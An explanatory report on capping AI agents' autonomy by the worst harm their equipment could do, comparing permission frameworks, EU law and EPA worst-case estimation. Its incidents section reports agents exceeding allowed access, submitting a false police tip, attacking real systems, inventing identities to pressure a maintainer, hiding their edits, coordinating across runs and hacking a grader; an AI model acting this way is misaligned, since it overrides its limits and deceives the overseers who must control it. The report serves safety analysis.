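# Limiting AI Permissions by the Physical Harm They Could Cause

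## What does it mean to limit an AI system by the harm its equipment could do?

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and takes actions through tools or machines to reach it. A language model that only drafts replies to a supplier becomes an agent when it can send them, pay the supplier's invoice or dispatch a truck to collect the goods. Each of these actions needs an actuator, which is anything an AI system uses to change the world. Engineers use the word for motors and valves, but here it also covers payment interfaces and web forms.

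One proposal for keeping AI agents safe is that an agent's freedom to act without human approval should shrink as the worst harm its equipment could do grows. Even a model with an excellent record would need a person's consent before opening a chlorine valve, while a mediocre one could reschedule meetings unsupervised. Much other work on agent safety concentrates on the model itself, through better training, harder tests and monitoring of its reasoning.

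A permission is what an AI system may do, and technically can do, with an actuator. These can differ, since a system told in writing to stay off the internet may still have a live connection. Autonomy is how far the system acts without a person approving or watching each step. An agent that can wire any sum has a broad permission but little autonomy if a clerk confirms each transfer, while an agent that can spend $50 a day without anyone checking has a narrow permission and a lot of autonomy. Reversibility is whether someone can undo the effect of an action, how fast, and at what cost.

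Capability, by contrast, is what the system could do if it had the means, such as write working software, plan a route or talk a stranger into a favour. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, separates capability from permission with an example from banking. A firm does not let an analyst sign for treasury payments, however gifted the analyst is. What people can do and what they may do on the firm's behalf are "different questions", which different people answer, and the firm records the answers in a register that someone audits. Neely adds that most companies deploying AI settle both questions with a single click and keep no register. Neely offers no survey to support that claim, but the distinction does not depend on it.

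### One model, three connections

Suppose a company connects the same model, without retraining it, first to an office calendar, then to a payment account, and then to the controls of a loaded fuel tanker.

At worst, the system could use the calendar to scramble every appointment and send some embarrassing invitations. Somebody may miss a court date, but a backup would restore most of the rest in minutes. With the payment account, it could lose everything in the account and any credit attached to it, and the bank may not be able to recall the money. With the tanker, it could start a fire in a crowded street, causing deaths that nothing can reverse.

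An AI system's consequence ceiling is the most harm it could do through its actuators with its limits in force, however badly it behaves. The term is not established in engineering, law or AI safety. Software engineers use a related term, blast radius, for how far the damage from one failure can spread. This differs from how severe the damage is, since a failure can spread widely and do little harm, or stay in one place and kill someone. The ceiling includes financial loss, although it is not physical, because a drained account can ruin a person and because most readers already know a hard limit of this kind, the spending cap on their bank cards.

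Changing the equipment or the time between checks changes the ceiling on harm, even if the model stays the same. If the tanker carries water, its ceiling drops to that of any heavy truck, and a speed limiter that the driving software cannot override lowers it further. A spending cap of $500 a day is a ceiling of $3,500 if an accountant reads the statement every week, and of $182,500 if nobody reads it for a year.

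### The argument for bounding severity first

Risk analysts commonly reckon expected harm as probability times severity. Where several separate bad outcomes are possible, they add up the products:

E = p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + … + pₙSₙ

Suppose no outcome can cause more harm than a ceiling C. Then the expected harm E is at most pC, where p is the probability that some bad outcome happens. Since p is at most 1, E cannot exceed C, even if the agent is certain to misbehave.

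Suppose an AI agent has a prepaid card loaded once with $500, and experts disagree about whether its chance of wasting all the money this year is one in a million or one in ten. The expected loss is between a twentieth of a cent and $50, and a company can tolerate that uncertainty. Now suppose the same model, with the same disputed odds, controls a tanker whose worst accident would kill twenty people. The expected toll is between 0.00002 and two deaths a year. Almost nobody would worry about the low figure, but the high one would stop the company from using the tanker, and the experts cannot say which is right.

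The case for starting with severity then runs as follows.

1. The expected harm from an agent is the probability that it misbehaves times the severity of what follows.
2. Nobody can yet estimate that probability well, least of all for a new model in a new job.
3. Engineers can often put an upper limit on severity by choosing or altering the equipment.
4. Such a limit holds down the expected harm whatever the probability turns out to be.
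5. Whoever deploys an agent should therefore bound the severity first, and grant autonomy freely where the ceiling is low and sparingly where it is high.

Quantifying the ceiling requires hazard calculations, and ranking agents by it requires a scoring scheme. The argument works without either as long as some ceiling exists, but it also relies on several assumptions that the numbered steps don't state.

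The limit has to hold whatever the model does, so a speed limiter doesn't count if the driving software can switch it off. The inventory of actuators also has to be complete. This is easier for a tanker, which carries a known quantity of a known fuel, than for an office assistant with open internet access, which can act through any website that accepts input from strangers and any person who reads its messages and believes them. The claim that severity can "often" be bounded therefore holds for machines and money, but much less for an open network connection.

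Harm also adds up, so a cap on each action is not enough. A thousand copies of one model, each with a $500 card, can lose half a million dollars. The copies share whatever flaw caused the first loss, so the other 999 can't be relied on to avoid the same mistake.

The case for starting with severity also depends on how little people know about the probability of harm. Passengers board airliners even though a crash could be catastrophic, because decades of flights have shown that crashes are rare. A comparable record for one AI model in one job would weaken that case, but such records are hard to build when developers replace their models within months. Limits can also prevent useful work. Keeping a fuel tanker in its depot stops it from harming anyone, but also from delivering fuel, which is one reason to doubt that worst-case harm should be the only consideration.

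### What AI agents did in 2026

A series of incidents in 2026 supports the second step, that nobody can estimate the probability of misbehaviour well. The mildest involved Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts them into four kinds. Claude ran commands on a server when it should not have, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that a site had restricted, and got round limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency.

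In one of these cases, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. It claimed to remember someone in the area who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank. A web form is one of the simplest actuators, but the worst harm this one could do was still to mislead a homicide investigation.

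The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a more serious incident. In July 2026, AISI ran an evaluation in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It ran the evaluation 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

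In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly objected to the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. This is directly relevant to the worry about copies, because runs that should have been separate were helping one another.

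The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But it said the margin in several cases was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody was in a position to reverse anything until the 28th, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and shut everything down within about an hour.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cyber evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection live. Claude's actual access, rather than the access described in its instructions, therefore set the limit on the harm it could do. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning roughly 141,000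 transcripts. The fourth dated from January 2026 but was not discovered until August. A much wider search then found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Set side by side, the two bodies' counts give very different impressions of how often models do this sort of thing.

| Where the count comes from | Serious unsanctioned behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 runs | about 1 in 5 |
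| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 runs | 1 in 35 |
| AISI, the five other models | 0 of 44 runs | none seen |
| Anthropic, first scan of cyber evaluations | 3 in about 141,000 transcripts | about 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic, wider search | 4 in about 481 million transcripts | about 1 in 120 million |

The highest rate is some 25 million times the lowest nonzero rate. The figures are compatible because in most of those 481 million transcripts, the model had neither a connection to the outside world nor a reason to attack anything. But a company about to give a model control of an unfamiliar actuator does not know which row describes its situation. Even if we treat the 44 runs as independent and the five models as one, the row with no incidents cannot rule out a true rate of about one in fifteen at 95 percent confidence.

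How far these findings apply to ordinary use is disputed. AISI stressed that its set-up contributed to the behaviour, because in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. It could not yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Anthropic called the conduct in its four incidents misaligned but narrow, since the models kept to the exercise and sometimes tried to stop it. It thought a repeat unlikely where nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack. However, the October report draws on internal use as well as tests, so milder lapses evidently can occur without a hacking exercise.

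A more charitable explanation is that the models mistook the real world for part of the game. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested this by rebuilding AISI's evaluation as a simulation. Mythos 5 did frequently reason that its targets were simulated, though on invalid grounds. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models showed similar results. When Anthropic edited a transcript from its own incidents to make clear that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and still took offensive actions. A model's correct answer about what would cause harm is therefore weak evidence that it will refrain from causing it.

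Commentators disagree about what kind of failure this is. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) seek a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They report that the safety community largely reads the year's events as a crisis of alignment, meaning that models do not reliably act as their makers intend. In the most prominent case they list, hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Which community is right makes little difference to the argument about severity, because a spending cap limits the loss equally well whether the agent escaped through bad training or bad network security.

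Both Anthropic and AISI responded in part by changing permissions. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access case by case, where it used to be the default in cyber tests. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. These changes apply the reasoning behind a consequence ceiling to a network connection. None of the agents in these incidents drove a vehicle or ran a pump, so the step from software to heavy machinery remains an inference, but a fairly small one, because a company can connect the same kind of model to either.

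### The model as an insider

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), reached a similar position from the corporate customer's perspective in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, published the day after Anthropic's October report. Companies give frontier models sensitive data and let them take critical actions, he argued, even though nobody can trace a model's faults to a particular piece of code, as engineers could with traditional software. He proposed that companies treat models as they treat powerful insiders, because any capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised", whether or not it is malicious. Companies have decades of practice in managing that risk by establishing identity, limiting privileges, logging activity and containing damage.

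Nadella's central demand is to separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". He says the controls on what a model can reach and do must sit outside the model, an idea he traces to a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. An authorised person must also always be able to stop a model mid-task. He is wary of using models to monitor other models, which can end in "nested black boxes". Anthropic's wider search relied on a model in this way, with Claude itself reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts that a first pass had flagged.

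This is an executive's argument from analogy, with no data behind it, and Microsoft sells software for managing identities and access. The analogy is also imperfect, but the differences between traders and AI agents are reasons for tighter limits on the agents. A bank can trust a human trader somewhat beyond the trader's formal limits because the trader fears dismissal and prison. An AI agent has no career to lose, and it can run as a thousand copies at once.

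Nadella does not say how tight the containment should be for any given job. His list would apply equally to the calendar and the tanker, whereas the consequence ceiling distinguishes between them. In December, Nadella's *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence* (2026) did suggest matching the model to the task, because a company that automates a routine workflow with an extraordinarily capable but unaligned model may take on more insider risk than it needs to. The ceiling is supposed to be set without regard to the model's capability, but a stronger model is more likely to find a way past a spending cap or a blocked connection, so a company that upgrades its model has to test again whether the old ceiling still holds.

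## Which frameworks set an AI agent's autonomy by consequence?

Nadella did not specify how tightly a company should contain an AI agent in a given job. Since 2025, researchers, companies and government agencies have published several frameworks for deciding this. All of them call for tighter control over more dangerous work, but they control different things. Some set how often a person must step in, while others set how long a permission lasts, which checks the owner must complete, or who may use the system.

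To compare them, take an agent that reads a chemical reactor's temperature and pressure and sets its coolant flow and reactant feed rate. The reaction gives off heat and speeds up as it gets hotter, so if the agent adds reactants too fast or cuts the coolant, the reaction can run away, burst the vessel and kill people nearby. Suppose the agent is good at the job and the plant's owner wants to leave it unsupervised overnight.

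### Choosing a level of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the work and asks the agent for help. At level 2, the two collaborate, and the user can take over any task. At level 3, the agent leads and consults the user, who can pause it and request changes but may not be able to take control directly. At level 4, the user only approves actions in risky situations. At level 5, the user observes and has little control beyond an emergency stop.

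One example is meant to show that autonomy is a design choice. The model, its tools and the request stay the same, and only the level of autonomy changes. The user asks the model to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the model suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 3, it plans and carries out the research itself, and asks the user which literature to explore further.

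The scale has no rule for which level a developer should pick for a dangerous job, so a developer could choose level 5. But Feng and colleagues note that level 1 suits high-stakes work that demands expertise, because mistakes there have serious consequences and someone must be accountable for them. On that advice, the reactor's operator would stay in charge and the agent would suggest settings.

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. A third-party body would certify how autonomously an agent behaves, so that other developers and other agents can predict its behavior. A plant owner could then refuse any agent certified above level 2. However, Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from the agent's operating environment, so a certificate earned on office work would not show how much harm the same agent could do at a reactor.

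Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, add a procedure for choosing the level. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil, where reviewers first rate what an agent can do, from C1 for a model that recognises patterns on request to C5 for a system that could run a whole operation. The rating caps the agent's Allowed Autonomy Level, so a C4 agent can receive A4 at most. The reviewers then weigh potential impact, reversibility, accountability and safeguards, and decide whether the risk is acceptable at that level. If it isn't, they try a lower one. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the application.

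| Level | User's role, in Feng and colleagues | What the agent may do, in Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Carry out one local task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Advise, while people take every action |
| 3 | Consultant | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the action or some other mitigation |
| 4 | Approver | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, without approval of each step |
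| 5 | Observer | Run operations within policies that people have authorised |

The numbers in the two scales do not correspond exactly. At level 2 of the older scale, an agent works on tasks of its own, while at A2 it may only give advice.

How much autonomy the reactor agent should have depends heavily on whether anyone can undo its actions. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes to a version-controlled repository as reversible, but not an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process. Suppose the reviewers rate the reactor agent C4. At A4, it could run unattended, but only if the company accepted irreversible actions that nobody had approved. At A3, an operator would have to approve each command unless the plant had some other way to limit the damage. At A2, the agent would recommend settings and the operator would enter them.

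One of ExxonMobil's own systems seems to belong at A2. It helps oil and gas engineers, who go through about 20,000 field reports a year. The reviewers rated it C3 but allow it only to advise, partly because nobody can correct wrongly sized equipment once it is down the well. Another system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is rated C4 and runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data, but people can check and reverse the results.

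The procedure depends heavily on how much risk the reviewers consider acceptable, and Zheng and colleagues leave that to whatever questionnaire a company already uses, so two chemical companies could give the same agent different permissions on identical reactors. The company making the judgement also has a conflict of interest, because it would save money by leaving the night shift unstaffed.

### Permission for one task at a time

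*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) classifies tasks partly by criticality, meaning how severe the consequences of failure would be, and by reversibility. An agent can hold standing permissions for routine work that is low in criticality and easy to reverse, based on its organisation, a safety certificate or a good reputation score. In high-stakes settings such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, it would get access only when a task requires it and lose it when the task ends. Where appropriate, a person or an outside body would have to approve the access first.

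The three, who work at Google DeepMind, are particularly concerned about the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker who cannot break into a system tricks an agent with valid credentials into misusing them. Expired credentials are no use to the attacker. To limit the same risk, an agent that hands part of a job to another agent should pass on only the permissions needed for that part.

At the reactor, a shift supervisor might let the agent raise the temperature by five degrees during one step of a batch. The agent could then change nothing until the next approval. This suits production in separate batches but works less well for a reactor that needs adjusting every few seconds, because the agent would need permission for the whole night, which is close to having it permanently.

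Tomašev and colleagues would also loosen the limits on trusted agents. An agent with a poor reputation would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while one with a good reputation would work with little intervention. They acknowledge that an agent could inflate its score by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. This is a serious problem for setting permissions by consequence, since a thousand correct calendar entries are poor evidence that an agent can manage a reactor. An AI agent may also be the one deciding how much autonomy to grant, because agents can delegate tasks to other agents. They suggest separate rules on which permissions a delegating agent may grant.

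The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) lets the organisation that runs an AI agent decide how much autonomy to give it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC issued this interim advice on 20 August 2026, following the year's incidents, and that formal guidance will eventually replace it. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, organisations should work out how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept before choosing controls. People can approve each action beforehand ("in the loop"), monitor the agent and intervene ("on the loop"), or leave it to run without review ("out of the loop"). For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight, technically enforced limits, live monitoring and named people responsible for the agent.

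The NCSC counts the systems an agent can reach and the credentials it holds, such as access keys and logged-in sessions, as part of the agent's blast radius. It also grades network restrictions on a four-level scale, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, where the model runs on the organisation's own hardware.

According to the advice, organisations may want to run agents during office hours at first, and extend to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The reactor's owner would therefore have to wait before leaving the agent unattended overnight. The advice also calls for organisations to always be able to "pull the plug". At a reactor this is not enough, because stopping the agent does not stop the reaction. A person or another device must take over the coolant, and a level 3 agent on the scale of Feng and colleagues might give its user no way to do that.

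The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) is more restrictive. Its guidance, written with international partners and published on 1 May, advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. Taken literally, this would bar the agent from the reactor's controls.

### When an average hides a catastrophe

The approaches so far rely on people to judge how serious the consequences would be. A scoring scheme promises more consistency. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve items. Besides autonomy, blast radius and reversibility, these include the agent's authority to act, its memory, the sensitivity of its data and the routes by which data could leak. The scores lead to one of three tiers:

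- Tier 3, high risk, if any item scores 3 or the agent operates at level 5 on the scale of Feng and colleagues.
- Tier 2, medium risk, if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5.
- Tier 1, low risk, if every item scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

Liu and colleagues applied this to seven types of agent. Their scores illustrate typical deployments and do not come from assessments of real systems.

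| Type of agent | Items scoring 3 | Total | Average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, such as one running business processes | 4 | 28 | 2.33 | 3 |
| Tool-using, such as one querying databases | 2 | 25 | 2.08 | 3 |
| Physical, such as a vehicle or surgical robot | 4 | 23 | 1.92 | 3 |
| Decision support | 1 | 17 | 1.42 | 3 |
| Payments and commerce | 0 | 15 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Knowledge assistant | 0 | 14 | 1.17 | 2 |
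| Code autocompletion | 0 | 14 | 1.17 | 2 |

Physical agents score 3 on autonomy, authority to act, blast radius and reversibility, 2 on three other items, and 1 on the remaining five, for an average of about 1.92 across the twelve items. By this average, surgical robots and driverless cars are less risky than an agent that looks things up in databases. Many of the items concern data, memory and connections to other software, and a robot can score low on those and still seriously injure someone.

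Physical agents reach Tier 3 anyway because a single 3 is enough. They have four, and also operate at level 5.

A rule based only on averages would give a different answer. Suppose an average of 1.5 separated low from medium risk, as the thresholds above suggest, and 2.5 separated medium from high. (The second figure is hypothetical, since Liu and colleagues set no such line.) Physical agents would then count as medium risk. If an agent scores 3 on k of n items and 1 on all the others, its average is

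1 + 2k/n

With twelve items, an agent that gets top scores only on blast radius and reversibility averages 1.33, which is low risk. With one top score it averages 1.17, the same as a chatbot that answers customers' questions. It would need nine top scores to reach 2.5. Adding more items makes the problem worse, because with 24 items, two top scores give an average of only 1.17.

The highest score is a better guide to catastrophe than the average because harms add up and do not cancel out. In the formula for expected harm, a small term for data leaks does not reduce the term for an explosion. Liu and colleagues adopted their rule for a similar reason, to keep averaging from hiding a high score.

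The average cannot help to separate low risk from medium under their own rules, though they kept it because they thought it did. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one item to score above 1, which already rules out Tier 1. They could delete the average without changing any agent's tier.

Setting the tier by the highest-scoring item also has drawbacks. It puts four of the seven types in Tier 3 and none in Tier 1. A system that only advises doctors shares the top tier with surgical robots because the sensitivity of its data scores a 3. The scheme flags the robots, but it also flags so much else that a safety team with limited time still has to work out where to start.

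The blast radius item doesn't help the team much. Its scale runs from a single user, through a department, to the whole enterprise or the public, so a mistaken email to every customer and a toxic cloud can both score 3. None of the twelve items measures how severe the harm would be. An agent that could kill a technician working alone might score 1 for blast radius, and only its reversibility score would reflect the danger.

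A single questionable score can also change the result. Liu and colleagues describe payment agents as executing purchases and payments, yet give them a 1 for authority to act, which their rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. Agents with full authority to execute transactions should get a 3 under the rubric. Changing the score to 3 raises the average only from 1.25 to 1.42, but moves the agents from Tier 2 to Tier 3. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users will interpret the rubric differently.

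A tier also determines which controls an agent needs more than how much autonomy it gets. Tier 3 calls for measures such as third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may require approval from the company's board. Once the reactor's owner has met these requirements, the tier itself does not forbid leaving the agent unsupervised at night. Adding a human approver would lower the agent's autonomy score, but the agent would stay in Tier 3, with the same controls, because blast radius and reversibility would still score 3.

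Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, also go by the highest score, but they use it to decide who may have a system. They assess the system's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record, and the most demanding of the four sets the tier. Using a system in fields such as biological design, aviation or the control of critical infrastructure requires a higher tier than using an equally capable system for general purposes. Anyone may use Tier 1 systems, while Tier 3 systems are only for vetted organisations, with identity checks, logs and a way to revoke access. Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers.

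A developer who offered the reactor agent for autonomous operation would put it in Tier 3. A vetted chemical company could still obtain it, and the tier would not determine which valves the agent could open. Toh and Jain also want suppliers of Tier 3 systems to keep the ability to monitor and withdraw them, typically by hosting them. This conflicts in practice with the NCSC's advice, because at its strictest network level the model runs on the plant's own hardware with no outside connection. The plant could satisfy both only through a special arrangement, such as a licensed private copy that it logs itself.

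### One reactor, six answers

| Framework | What the reactor agent may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Act at any level, though level 1 fits best | Its developer |
| Zheng and colleagues | Recommend settings, or act with approval or other mitigation | The company's reviewers |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Change settings during one approved task | Whoever delegates the task |
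| NCSC, in Turner's account | Act under human oversight and enforced limits, in office hours at first | The organisation running it |
| Liu and colleagues | Act at any level, after Tier 3 checks | The company, perhaps its board |
| Toh and Jain | Whatever a vetted owner permits | An independent body |

The frameworks from Zheng and colleagues, Tomašev and colleagues, and the NCSC are the least favourable to the owner's plan for an unattended night. Under the two schemes that use tiers, the plan could go ahead once the required paperwork was complete.

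If permissions should depend on the worst possible harm, they should expand as that harm falls. Suppose the owner replaces the reactor with a small flask behind a shield, where the worst outcome is $20 of wasted chemicals. ExxonMobil's procedure would let reviewers approve A4 for a C4 agent, since so little could go wrong. Tomašev and colleagues would probably allow a standing permission, even though nobody can recover the chemicals. But Liu and colleagues put every level 5 agent in Tier 3, and Toh and Jain put every system offered for autonomous operation there. An agent left alone with the flask would therefore be in the same tier as one left alone with the reactor. Both schemes class autonomy as a danger in itself, so they restrict it even where the consequences are small.

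None of the six frameworks attaches a numerical reliability target to a level of harm, although engineers do this for industrial safeguards by assigning them safety integrity levels.

### AI as a safety component in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, unlike the frameworks above, is binding law. It classes certain systems as high-risk and imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on those who make and use them, but it does not set a level of autonomy. A system can be classed as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device.

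The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and narrowed that category. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system now serves a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems used solely to optimise performance, improve efficiency or make automation more convenient do not count as safety components, but a system whose failure or malfunction would endanger people still does. This last test comes close to a consequence ceiling because it depends on what a failure would do, however unlikely the failure is.

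Suppose a developer sells the reactor agent as a tool for raising yield. An agent that only optimised yield would fall outside the category. This agent's failure could also cause a runaway reaction, so it would probably be a safety component wherever EU product law covers the reactor. But if the plant has an interlock that cuts off the reactants at a set temperature, whatever the agent commands, the developer could argue that the agent's failure no longer endangers anyone. If regulators accepted this, the law would reward companies for lowering the ceiling on the harm an agent can cause, although somebody would still have to prove that the interlock works.

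These duties do not apply yet. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported, and they postponed the high-risk rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas, including critical infrastructure.
- 2 August 2028 for safety components of products.

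The duties had been due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. According to Orrick, a stand-alone system that reaches the market before the new date is exempt from them unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exclusion for optimisation and convenience also applies only from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

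According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the AI Act no longer applies directly to products under the EU's Machinery Regulation. The European Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. The AI Act will still determine whether a factory robot's software is high-risk, but its maker's resulting obligations will come from machinery law.

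### Do the frameworks reduce harm?

Nobody has yet shown that any of these frameworks reduces harm. Feng et al., Tomašev et al., and Toh and Jain propose frameworks but report no results from deployment, and the scores from Liu et al. are hypothetical. The EU's high-risk duties do not yet apply. Turner reports that the NCSC expects good practice to change as the evidence develops.

ExxonMobil comes closest, with two working systems. Zheng and colleagues say these demonstrate that their framework manages risk effectively, but they report no count of errors or accidents and no comparison with similar systems that did not go through the procedure. The two cases show that reviewers were willing to hold an agent one level below its capability, but not whether doing so prevented any accidents.

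Some limits on agents clearly work. An agent with no internet connection, for example, cannot use the internet to attack a stranger's server. But no one has yet tested whether these frameworks lead people to choose the right limits, or whether the human approval that several of them rely on would catch mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions. An operator who enters two hundred recommended settings a night may stop checking them, and the agent would then effectively control the reactor even though its official role is only to advise.

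Reviewers' consistency in assigning levels would be easier to study than accidents, which are rare. Zheng and colleagues plan to examine how the levels reviewers assign vary between applications. A company could begin by giving two review teams the same description of the reactor agent and checking whether they independently choose the same level.

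## How can the worst-case harm be estimated?

Most frameworks for setting an agent's autonomy leave the size of the worst outcome to a reviewer's judgement or to a score from 1 to 3. Regulators of chemical plants, drones and rockets have had to put figures on it, and much of their method carries over to AI agents. An estimate for one agent takes five steps:

1. List every actuator the agent can reach, whether or not its job requires it.
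2. For each one, find the physical quantity that limits the damage, such as energy, force, the mass of a toxic gas or a sum of money.
3. Count the people and property within reach of that quantity.
4. If the harm builds up over time, multiply its rate by the longest time that misuse could run before someone stops it.
5. Subtract whatever people could reliably undo.

| Actuator | What limits the damage | Who is exposed |
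|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Force and speed | People within its reach |
| Chlorine valve | Mass of gas in the tank | People downwind |
| Truck | Energy of motion, plus the cargo | People along the route |
| Payment account | Balance and credit | The owner and its creditors |
| Email account | Nothing physical | Anyone affected by people who believe a message |

Leaving an actuator off the list means treating it as harmless. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which examines 177,000 agent tools, points out that a model's tendency to misbehave leads to harmful actions only if the model has the tools to carry them out. The list also goes out of date, particularly now that AI coding agents can build tools for other agents.

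Permissions that the agent never uses belong on the list too. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, compare them to an undrawn credit line. Banks count part of the unused credit as exposure because a borrower in trouble may draw on it. Similarly, an agent under attack may start using access that has gone unused for months.

An agent can also do harm by failing to act. If an agent running a chemical reactor leaves the coolant off, the result may be as bad as if it had added too much reactant. Engineers look for such cases with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines controllers, commands and feedback to find unsafe control actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this method and says a hazard analysis should record who or what could be hurt, what would trigger the harm, which signals would reveal it, and how severe it could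 be.

To count who is exposed, the company has to consider what the machine is being used for. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on everyday tasks altered to be riskier. In one task, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The user may lose some work if the computer is running video-editing software, but a patient may die from the same command if the computer is running an intensive-care monitor.

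Time matters for anything that leaks, spends or repeats. Suppose an agent runs a pump that can add 5 litres of a corrosive chemical an hour to a swimming pool from a 200-litre tank. If a technician checks every 8 hours, at most 40 litres can go in between checks. Over an unattended weekend of 60 hours, the pump could deliver 300 litres, but the tank would run dry at 200. The most that can escape is therefore

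Q = min(S, r × t)

where S is the stock, r is the fastest rate of release and t is the time until somebody stops it. That time includes noticing the problem, which took AISI's staff three days. A company also cannot count on agents to be more careful when nobody is checking. When Shang and colleagues removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, 52.3 percent of the cases that models had previously handled safely became unsafe.

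Nagaraj and Lee measure reversibility with a recovery rate, the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If each is 90 percent, the recovery rate is 81 percent and about a fifth of the loss remains on average. However, recovery tends to fail when the damage is greatest. In their simulation, which uses illustrative figures, an attack cuts the recovery rate from 85 to 25 percent and makes the agent's reach 2.5 times as wide, which together make the loss from a harmful action more than twelve times as large. Multiplying the average of each factor gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the simulation's actual average was $1,775.

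A ceiling on harm should therefore subtract only losses that people could recover even if the agent had hidden its actions, as one of AISI's agents did, and should subtract nothing for deaths.

### The EPA's worst case for chemical plants

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires plants that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances to estimate what a release would do. The rule, 40 CFR Part 68, appears under the title *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

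For the worst case, the company assumes that the vessel or pipe holding the largest quantity empties completely. It assumes that a toxic gas escapes over ten minutes, so 900 kilograms of chlorine would come out at 90 kilograms a minute. It also normally has to assume a wind of only 1.5 metres per second and very stable air, so that the cloud disperses slowly. It then calculates how far the gas would travel before thinning to a specified concentration, draws a circle with that radius around the tank, and counts the residents inside.

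In its worst-case estimate, the company may count passive barriers, which work without human, mechanical or other energy input, as long as they would survive the accident. An example is an earth bank that holds back spills from a tank. The company may not count active controls, such as alarms and automatic shut-off systems. The EPA's *Active mitigation systems (e.g., scrubbers) and alternative release scenarios* applies this rule to a wastewater plant, which must leave its chlorine scrubber out of the worst case even though the scrubber is designed to stop any release from reaching a toxic level off-site.

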